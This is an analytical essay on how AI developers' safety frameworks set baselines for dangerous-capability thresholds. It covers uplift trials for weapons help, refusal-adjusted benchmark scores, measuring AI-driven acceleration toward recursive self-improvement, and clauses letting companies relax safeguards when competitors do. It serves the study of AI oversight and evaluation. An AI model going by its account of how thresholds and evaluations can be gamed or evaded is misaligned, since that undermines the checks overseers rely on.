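Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no appendix of detailed thresholds, so it no longer includes the comparison with 2023, which was not in the old main text. The threshold for novices still refers to a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and it keeps the phrase "create/obtain and deploy" from the old main text. It now covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, whereas version 2.0 also included radiological and nuclear weapons.

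The missing date has probably not weakened Anthropic's own safeguards so far, because the company already applies the protections it associates with this threshold and promises in version 3.4 to maintain or improve them. It matters more for Anthropic's recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that developers argue that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but one developer could measure that change from 2023 and another from last month.

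In May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons in version 3.3. Its changelog for version 3.4, published in July, lists no further change to it, so the current wording presumably dates from May.

| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Functionally substitutes for scarce expertise |
| Who uses it | For example, moderately resourced teams backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
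| Potential harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Baseline | None stated | Best AI models as of 2023, given as an example |

ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks changes to companies' terms, notes that Anthropic, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, called the revision a clarification. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic uses the word "revises", which seems more accurate. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team without replacing the scarcest specialists could cross only the old threshold. The old threshold also required much greater harm than a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 would cause, so a model that replaces those specialists for such a weapon could cross only the new one.

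The new wording is therefore weaker in some ways and stronger in others. It is clearer about the baseline, although "for example" leaves Anthropic free to use another. The change from "helps" to "substitutes" also requires different evidence. An evaluator has to compare people with and without a model to show that it helps, but has to compare the model with specialists to show that it substitutes for one, and there may be only hundreds of them in the world.

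### How an uplift trial sets the baseline

An uplift trial is the most direct way to measure help. Researchers recruit people who fit the threshold's description, such as novices with some technical background, and randomly assign them to work with or without the model. They then count how many people in each group reach the endpoint, an outcome they chose in advance. People who choose to use a chatbot may be more skilled or motivated than people who don't, but random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in their results comes from the model or from luck.

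The control arm is the group that works without the model, and its working conditions are the baseline. If a threshold refers to 2021 but the control arm uses the internet of 2025, the trial measures uplift over the internet of 2025. Statistical adjustment cannot recover the uplift over 2021 conditions, because nobody in the trial worked under them.

The outcome a trial measures also matters. Anthropic's 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4, for example, had participants write plans instead of doing laboratory work. Written plans are safer and cheaper to test, but a person can write a good plan and still fail in the laboratory. Measuring laboratory success is closer to the actual danger, but few novices succeed, so the trial needs many more people to detect an effect.

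The length of a trial can also affect the result. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy described attackers with up to a year, much longer than most researchers can keep volunteers in a trial. Over a year, people in the control arm might learn from textbooks what the model explains in an afternoon, in which case a short trial would overstate the uplift. But people with the model might also get better at using it over a year, so a short trial could equally understate the uplift.

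### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. One group had the language models of mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. The primary endpoint was completing the whole series, which was achieved by 5.2% of the language-model group and 6.6% of the internet-only group.

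These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. One more success in the first group would have made the rates practically equal, so the trial is no evidence that the models made people perform worse. It is also only weak evidence that the models made no difference. The ratio of the two rates is about 0.8, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.8, so the results are consistent with the models having more than doubled a novice's chance of finishing or cut it by more than half.

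The problem is that success is rare, not that the trial was badly designed. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, researchers need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, and theirs was already a large trial for laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues therefore also looked at the individual tasks, where successes were more common. People with language models did slightly better on four of the five. By pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a doubling. This estimate uses more data than the primary endpoint, but it is post hoc, made after the researchers saw the results. Such estimates deserve less trust because there are many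 reasonable ways to pool the same data.

The models of mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help at most, though a doubling remains possible. The result is weak evidence about the stronger models that companies have released since.

The trial doesn't directly test any of the published thresholds either. Its control arm had the internet of 2025 but was supposed to not use language models. OpenAI's threshold requires a comparison with the tools of 2021, and Microsoft's baseline of currently available tools would include language models, which anyone could use in 2025. The trial's baseline is closest to OpenAI's, provided that the rest of the internet became no more useful to novices between 2021 and 2025.

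### When the control arm has AI too

A researcher who wanted a control arm limited to the tools of 2021 would now have to take tools away from participants. Google has shown AI-written summaries above many search results since 2024. Researchers can hide these summaries and block the main chatbots, but AI-written pages still appear among the ordinary results. Participants may also have learned useful things from a chatbot before the trial, and some may secretly use one during it.

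Researchers could also restrict the control arm to web pages saved before 2022. But they cannot bring back the search engine that people used to find those pages, and participants who are used to asking an AI may be worse at web searching than people were in 2021. This error has the opposite effect, handicapping the control arm and making the model look more helpful than it is.

The effect of AI leaking into the control arm is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let p₁ be the success rate with the model, p₀ the rate without any AI, and c the share of the control arm that gets help as good as the model's. The control arm's success rate is then p₀ + c(p₁ − p₀), and the measured difference is

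(1 − c)(p₁ − p₀).

If the true success rate is 30% with such help and 10% without it, and half of the control arm gets it, the control arm scores 20%. The measured uplift falls from 20 points to 10, and the ratio from 3x to 1.5x. A developer with a 2x threshold would conclude that its model was below the threshold, even though the model was no less capable.

Measured uplift can also shrink over time while people become more capable. Suppose that in the first trial 10% of novices succeed with a search engine and 30% with the best model. Three years later, 50% succeed with the best model, but 35% succeed with a search engine because search engines now have AI built in. The uplift has fallen from 20 points to 15, and from 3x to about 1.4x, even though novices with a search engine now do better than those with the best model did in the first trial. Compared with the original 10%, the new model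 provides 40 points of uplift, or 5x.

A report that gave only the two uplift figures would make the danger seem to be receding. To prevent this, researchers need to publish each group's success rate, the difference or ratio between them, and which AI tools the control group could use. Readers could then see whether uplift fell because the model became less useful or because the control group became more capable.

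### The case for a current baseline

The tools of 2021 are hard to recreate, which is one reason to use current tools instead. Researchers can give the control group an ordinary computer and let people work as they normally would, without restricting their browsing or guessing what a search engine would have returned years ago. The result therefore has a clear meaning for the year of the trial.

Comparing a model with today's tools also shows what its release would change for attackers, who will not limit themselves to the tools of 2021. A developer that compared models only with the tools of 2021 could inconvenience many biologists by putting strict safeguards on a model that changes little, and could overlook a model that changes a lot.

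A fixed baseline also becomes less informative as models improve. Once every leading model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021, the threshold no longer distinguishes between them. It still keeps the safeguards in place, but it cannot show how much more dangerous the next model is than the last.

"Current tools" is also vague. The control arm could have a popular chatbot that refuses dangerous questions, or an open-weights model modified not to refuse them. A new model might offer large uplift over the chatbot and none over the modified model. A determined attacker would more realistically use the modified model, while a typical novice may be more likely to use something like the chatbot. A developer that wanted a low uplift figure would choose the stronger tool for its control arm.

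Researchers could compare a new model with both pre-AI and current tools by running a trial with three groups: one with the internet but no AI, one with the AI tools already available, and one with the new model. The obstacle is the expense of recruiting enough participants. Splitting 153 people into three groups would leave 51 in each, and Hong and colleagues' groups were already too small to measure a doubling reliably.

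### Test scores in place of a control arm

Developers release models much more often than anyone can run a laboratory trial, so they usually rely on automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. A low score can help rule this out, but a high one doesn't prove it. The company makes the final decision by weighing all the evidence, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

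In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that it provides only to organisations it approves. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions on subjects that can serve both science and harm. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports both models' results on a test of biological risk knowledge, for which OpenAI treats 80% as a sign of High capability:

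| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Score, with refusals not counted as correct | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Score, with refusals counted as correct | not reported | 85.0% |

The two models have identical weights, so the 15-point gap in the middle row reflects their willingness to answer more than their knowledge. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to estimate the ability that safety training may be hiding. This cautious rule decides the outcome here, because GPT-Rosalind-6 scores above 80% only when refusals count as correct. After this adjustment, the model exceeded the High levels on three of four tests, and OpenAI rated it High.

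None of these tests includes a novice with the tools of 2021. The 80% level is someone's judgment that a model with that score would give such a novice meaningful help. One advantage over a control arm is that the level doesn't change when search engines improve. But nobody can tell from the score alone whether 80% is the right level. Hong and colleagues' trial is a reason for doubt, since models that did well on biology tests had no detectable effect on how many novices finished the work.

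Tests, like trials, need matching conditions. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, gave Astra 61.6% on a test called World Class Bio. Infobae reports that OpenAI later corrected this to 59.2%, because Astra had web search switched on for the original score and the models in the comparison did not. The correction was only 2.4 points, but it would have changed the result if the cut-off had been 60%.

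## Doubling the rate of AI progress: the choice of the normal rate

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Faster research could bring every other danger, including help with weapons, before anyone has prepared for it. Research could also keep accelerating if each model helps build a better successor, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's main test is whether the rate of progress has doubled. The baseline is therefore a rate rather than a set of tools, and someone has to decide which rate is normal.

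The obvious normal rate is the speed at which the company would progress without AI. Nobody can observe that speed once all the company's researchers use AI, so evaluators have to estimate it or use the pace of some earlier period, which varies a lot with the period chosen.

### Anthropic's wording since 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could either do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with algorithms that get more out of the same computers. In March 2025, Anthropic split this into two thresholds, one for replacing the entry-level researcher and a higher one for causing the acceleration.

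The lower threshold became hard to judge. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, the company conceded that ruling it out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the junior researcher and made a doubling the working test. It has since changed the baseline for that doubling twice:

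| Version | Normal rate | What continuing the trend must imply |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (February 2026) | AI progress in 2018–2024 | Nothing stated |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The rate expected without significant AI contributions | It "could lead to even greater acceleration" |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Both that expected rate and the fastest extended rate observed without such contributions | It "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" |

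In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic asked whether a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling the growth of AI capabilities as a whole or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said in April that it meant the growth of capabilities as a whole, and called the new wording a minor update that did not significantly change the policy's substance.

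The new wording settled that ambiguity, but it also replaced a fixed baseline, the average pace of 2018–2024, with a counterfactual one, the pace Anthropic would expect without AI. That expected pace rises when the company buys more computers or hires more people, and falls when good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic was more forthcoming in the policy's changelog, where it said that the revision involved "some substantive changes".

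Version 3.1 also added the condition that automating research, rather than adding staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic also created a separate criterion, under which a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.

Version 3.1 required the current rate of progress to be at least twice the rate expected without AI. In version 3.4, Anthropic kept that condition and added that the current rate must also be at least twice the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The threshold is therefore at least as hard to meet as in version 3.1. It is probably also higher than in version 3.0, since the fastest stretch of a period is normally faster than the period's average.

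### Why double the rate means 81x and not 18x

AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power grows 3x and algorithms become 3x as efficient, which together make a 9x effective scale-up. Doubling that rate gives a scale-up of about 81x (9 × 9) in a single year, rather than the 18x that comes from doubling the growth factor.

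More generally, if the normal growth factor is g, the threshold is g², so any factor by which the baseline is wrong is squared too. Suppose a company grows 100x in a year. That exceeds the threshold if the normal rate is 9x (a threshold of 81x), but not if it is 12x (a threshold of 144x). Evaluators who disagreed only about the normal rate would therefore disagree about whether the company had to act.

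Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Researchers also need computers for their experiments, for instance. If the rate of progress grew with the square root of productivity, doubling productivity would multiply the rate by only about 1.4, and doubling the rate would take four times the productivity.

The gap between the two measures seems to be large in practice. In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimates that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast over the past year as before. People are poor judges of their own productivity,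 and these answers came from informal polls and interviews, so the true multiple could be much lower than 12, but it would have to be six times lower to match the change in the pace of progress.

OpenAI's self-improvement threshold uses its own researchers, as they worked in 2024, as the reference. A dated baseline like this doesn't rise when OpenAI hires people or buys computers. But it becomes harder to use each year, because nobody at the company works as they did in 2024 and fewer people remember how long things took. One company's threshold can also be crossed before the other's. If the self-reports at Anthropic are even roughly right, Anthropic would already be well past a threshold of doubled productivity, while whether the rate of progress has doubled is still a close call.

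### When AI only offsets a slowdown

In the changelog for version 3.4, Anthropic says it would not consider the threshold met if AI were dramatically speeding up research but other factors slowed it enough that the overall rate stayed constant or fell.

Suppose a company's models used to improve by 10 points a year on some index. Now that the easy ideas have run out, they would improve by only 5 points a year without AI, but AI adds another 5, so the observed rate is still 10. That is double the normal rate under a purely counterfactual baseline, which is 5, but equal to the normal rate under a historical baseline, which is 10. Version 3.4 requires the rate to be double both baselines, so the threshold is not met. Under version 3.1, which had only the expected rate, the threshold arguably would have been met.

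Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If the two effects have cancelled out so far, there is good reason to expect them to keep doing so, and progress would then continue at its old pace. This fits the purpose of the safeguards fairly well, because the time a company or government has to prepare for the next model depends on how fast models actually improve, not on how fast they would have improved without AI.

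But the offset may not last. If the slowdown in the example came from a chip shortage and a new data centre ended it, the rate without AI would return to 10. If AI still doubled that rate, the overall rate would jump to 20 and the company would suddenly cross the threshold. An evaluator who tracked only the overall rate would have seen no change until then. Measuring the rate without AI, if that were possible, would have given an earlier warning by showing that half of the company's progress came from AI.

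Using the historical rate can spare an evaluator from estimating the rate of progress without AI, which can't be observed. If the evaluator neither observes nor expects progress at twice the pace of the best earlier period, version 3.4 rules out a crossing by this route, whatever the rate without AI would have been. That rate matters only if progress has doubled in pace or is likely to.

### The same pace against two normal rates

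The historical rate of AI progress depends on the years used to calculate it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, can show this. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. Epoch estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so success on a hard benchmark counts for more than success on an easy one. The index's zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 75, but the number of points the best model gains in a year is still meaningful.

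In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI put that gain at about 15 points a year since April 2024. That was about 90% faster than before, which makes the earlier rate about 8 points a year. By Epoch's figures, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year.

| Normal rate | Points a year | Rate needed to double it | Pace from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra |
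|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | about 8 | about 16 | about 2x |
| Since April 2024 | about 15 | about 30 | about 1.1x |

The latest pace is right at a 2x threshold if the normal rate is taken from the earlier years. If it is taken from the later years, the latest pace is barely faster than normal and would have to nearly double to reach the threshold. METR's doubling times also depend on the starting year, so using them requires the same choice.

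The two rows roughly match two versions of Anthropic's policy. The baseline period in version 3.0 ended in 2024, as the first row does. Under version 3.4, the normal rate could be the faster one in the second row, provided that AI contributed little to progress since April 2024. If AI contributed significantly, those years don't count towards the baseline, which falls back towards 8 points.

An evaluator therefore has to know what caused an earlier acceleration before judging the current one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused its speed-up in 2025. That judgment sets a high baseline, because a fast year that AI did not cause counts as normal. Anthropic also believed that its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend since then.

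The figure of 16 points comes from two models, and small corrections to either score would move the first row above or below 2x. The comparison also assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress at 160 as at 130. Multiplying all scores by a constant would leave the ratio between two rates unchanged, but stretching the upper end of the scale would make the same benchmark results look like an acceleration. These figures also measure only the rate of progress, which new training methods or more computing power could double without any help from AI.

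### Anthropic's estimates and METR's

Anthropic uses a version of Epoch's index for its own models, and the estimates in its system cards have gradually approached the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports a speed-up of at least 1.5x in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x in a card for one of the smaller Haiku models. Both figures are below 2x, but "at least 1.5x" is a lower bound, so it doesn't rule out a doubling.

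In the November investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. METR also made a broader judgment, not tied to the index alone, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3x to 3x.

These results look inconsistent with the second row of the table, in which the best models of the past year improved hardly faster than normal. This is partly because METR counted models that Anthropic had not released, including three that finished training between July and October 2026. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise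 stayed the same. Epoch's figures also follow the best model from any company, while METR followed only Anthropic, and a single company can speed up by catching up with its rivals.

A single jump is easy to mistake for a faster trend. If a company normally gains 15 points a year and one model adds an extra 15, the rate for that year is 30, or double. If the old pace then resumes, the average over three years is 20 points a year, or 1.3x. Anthropic's policy guards against this when measuring the fastest past rate, which has to hold over at least three generations of models, but not when defining a doubling, which refers to a single year.

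The choice of reference period matters as much for Anthropic's models as for Epoch's index. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, about when Epoch's faster period begins. If Anthropic's models had sped up then by the same 90% as the best models overall, a further 1.9x speedup would make their current pace about 3.6 times the rate before 2024. That would be well past the threshold of version 3.0, whereas the result against the more recent baseline is too close to the threshold to tell whether it has been crossed.

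In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted report and, according to Zinner, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

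The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. With an interval as wide as 1.5x to 2.8x, evaluators cannot tell whether a company's rate has doubled until it is well above or well below double. A company that waits for clear evidence of a doubling will therefore probably act late, and one that acts as soon as a doubling is plausible will sometimes act when none has happened.

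### Estimating the rate without AI

Even if the rate has doubled, someone still has to work out how much of the increase came from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez's summary of METR's findings in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

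That share gives an estimate of the missing rate. If the old rate is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, so the rate without AI would now be about 1.18. The current rate is then 1.9 times the old rate but only about 1.6 times the rate without AI. Because other factors have also sped up somewhat, the counterfactual baseline is harder to double than the old rate, whereas it was easier to double in the case in Anthropic's changelog, where other factors had slowed down. If AI's share of the speed-up stayed at 80%, the current rate would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one before it was double the rate without AI.

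Anthropic may not intend so strict a test. If the first condition already required AI itself to double the rate, a second condition requiring only a plausible and substantial contribution from AI would add little. It is more natural to read the expected rate as a projection of the earlier trend and to treat the cause as a separate question. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the policy in roughly this way. She asks whether progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and whether AI is a plausible cause. She concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

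The 80% is a judgment that outsiders can hardly check. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

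Asking researchers does not solve the problem. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR (2026) concluded provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought the report had overlooked that progress could accelerate substantially well before AI did all of the work.

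An experiment could only partly show how fast a company would advance without AI. The company could withhold AI from a random group of researchers for a month and compare what they got done with what the other researchers got done. This would measure how much AI helps with a month's tasks, much as an uplift trial measures how much it helps novices in a laboratory. But the group would still use code, data and ideas that colleagues had produced with AI, and a company that had never had AI would have hired and organised its staff differently.

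### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

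The two statements are compatible, as Zinner points out, because the policy applies should Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling. It makes sense to allow expectations because benchmark scores reflect research done months earlier, so by the time they show a doubling, the faster research is already under way. In an earlier amendment, on 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

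Outsiders are also less able to check expectations than any other part of the comparison. Both rates are now estimates, since the rate without AI is a counterfactual and the rate with AI is a forecast. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when it expects it, and it kept METR from publishing material that included its forecasts for future models. In this case the company reached the less convenient conclusion, which makes its judgment more credible. A company that forecast a slowdown could use the same discretion to conclude that it had not met the threshold.

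What the decision requires is less clear. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must obtain an external review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, one that Anthropic has concluded crosses this threshold. But a doubled rate of progress describes a company over a period, not a single model. If the threshold is met only because of models that Anthropic expects to build, on a literal reading it may have no highly capable model yet. In its 10 November filing, Anthropic removed an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

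## Safeguards that depend on what competitors release

Some safety frameworks let a developer whose model crosses a threshold relax its promised safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker protections. The baseline is then another company's conduct, which can change suddenly and is only partly visible to outsiders. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen published frameworks compared risk with that of competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly, according to Williams and colleagues. These were the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

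### What companies allowed themselves in 2025

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no clause about competitors. The company added one in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it the next day. The clause lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the risk has changed, judge that an adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The framework itself, as quoted by Williams and colleagues, requires OpenAI to share information to support that claim.

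If the competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remain more protective with only slightly stronger ones. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from the limit on overall risk, which depends on what OpenAI counts as a "meaningful" increase.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had a looser clause. The company presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But a footnote said that if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own addition to the risk would be small. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The footnote did not commit Anthropic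 to staying more careful than the competitor, and it allowed the company to act on a forecast of the competitor's actions. Anthropic's original 2023 policy had allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency" and only in consultation with governments.

Google DeepMind has changed its wording on competitors with each version of its framework. The 2024 version did not mention them. In February 2025, DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The version that Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that September dropped this line. DeepMind still argued that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them, but the framework now explicitly allowed for adjustments to security instead. DeepMind could lower the recommended level of protection against theft of a model's weights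 if the model's capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

Meta put the comparison into the threshold itself by asking whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither would meet such a threshold on a literal reading, even if withholding both would have prevented an attack.

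Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to that of mine owners whose worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, because they set aside the "but for" test when several parties contribute to a harm. A company that recognised a danger and later weakened its safeguards would also find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

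Meta's cyber thresholds contain a second moving baseline. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Meta's scenarios, including a fully automated scam that costs significantly less than the same service on the black market. If criminals use AI to offer cheaper scams, the black-market price falls, and a new model has to run the scam for even less to meet the threshold.

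It is unclear whether any company has relied on a competitor's release to relax its safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce such a change. When Astra reached the Critical level in September 2026, OpenAI called for stronger safeguards. Meta and Amazon might have nothing to announce, because their thresholds include the comparison with competitors' releases, and either company would conclude that its model had not crossed the threshold.

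OpenAI may drop its clause in the rewrite of its framework. Using the clause could already conflict with the separate framework that OpenAI published for regulators in May 2026. In that framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough, with no exception for what competitors release. OpenAI decides for itself which level of risk is acceptable. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

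### Anthropic's new starting point

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped both the footnote and the promise it qualified. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that this changed the baseline for future safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts from a less demanding plan and adds stronger safeguards if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. It did not weaken its existing safeguards.

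For each threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. For AI that could replace scarce weapons experts, for example, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its current ones. Its recommendation for the industry is stricter and would probably require security close to the RAND SL4 standard, which is meant to stop even state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic writes that it cannot promise to follow such recommendations on its own.

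Competitors' weak safeguards can still help justify a release. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and defends going ahead partly because others pose that risk anyway, its risk report must include a marginal-risk analysis. The analysis must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, state the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must approve it too.

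These rules make the reasoning more visible than the old footnote did. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its contribution is relatively small. But it sets no upper limit on the absolute risk it may accept after such an analysis.

Anthropic makes three further commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk |
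| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A company that cannot tell what its competitors are doing has to keep its safeguards under OpenAI's clause, but under Anthropic's policy the extra commitments do not apply to it, because each requires clear or strong evidence. A single careless competitor is enough to rule out the commitment in the second row.

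The commitment in the first row may rarely apply either. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2026 that leading US companies are often only a few months apart. With a gap that small, Anthropic would find it hard to show that nobody else will soon have such a model. The policy still lets Anthropic pause in other situations, and the company writes that it would strongly consider doing so.

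### Why developers want these clauses

One argument for these clauses is that a company's restraint may not reduce total risk. Suppose anyone can download a model that will guide a novice through making a weapon, and nobody can recall the model. If a second company blocks its own model from giving the same help, it will stop few determined attackers and will refuse some legitimate questions from biologists. The staff who build and maintain those blocks could instead work on a danger that no other model poses yet. The argument is stronger still for protection against theft, since a thief gains little from stealing a model when an equally capable one is free.

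The other argument, made by Anthropic, is that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. A single company may also be unable to achieve some safeguards alone. When it introduced version 3.0, Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that its highest security level is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A company that promised to reach that level before continuing would have to stop until the level became achievable.

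Promises that a company is unlikely to keep also create bad incentives. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's concern that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. They add that if Anthropic had kept both the promise and the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal contribution was small even when it wasn't. They were unhappy about the new policy at first but came to prefer openly acknowledged limits to a commitment that the company would not follow.

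The argument about losing the lead is stronger the longer a company would have to stop. Mathur reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its safeguards. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. A company can therefore evidently tolerate some delay that its competitors' conduct doesn't require. But six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, and an open-ended pause would eliminate that lead.

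thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, one of which cites Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Any company can make this argument about itself. Every company that believes it is the most careful has the same reason to keep going, though at most one can be right. The argument is convincing only if the leader uses its lead for safety, which outsiders can partly check.

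### What a company would have to know about its rival

According to Williams and colleagues, a company must determine three things before relaxing its safeguards: whether the competitor's model is over the threshold, whether that model's safeguards are weaker, and whether total risk would stay about the same. They found that companies' frameworks do not explain how the companies would determine any of these.

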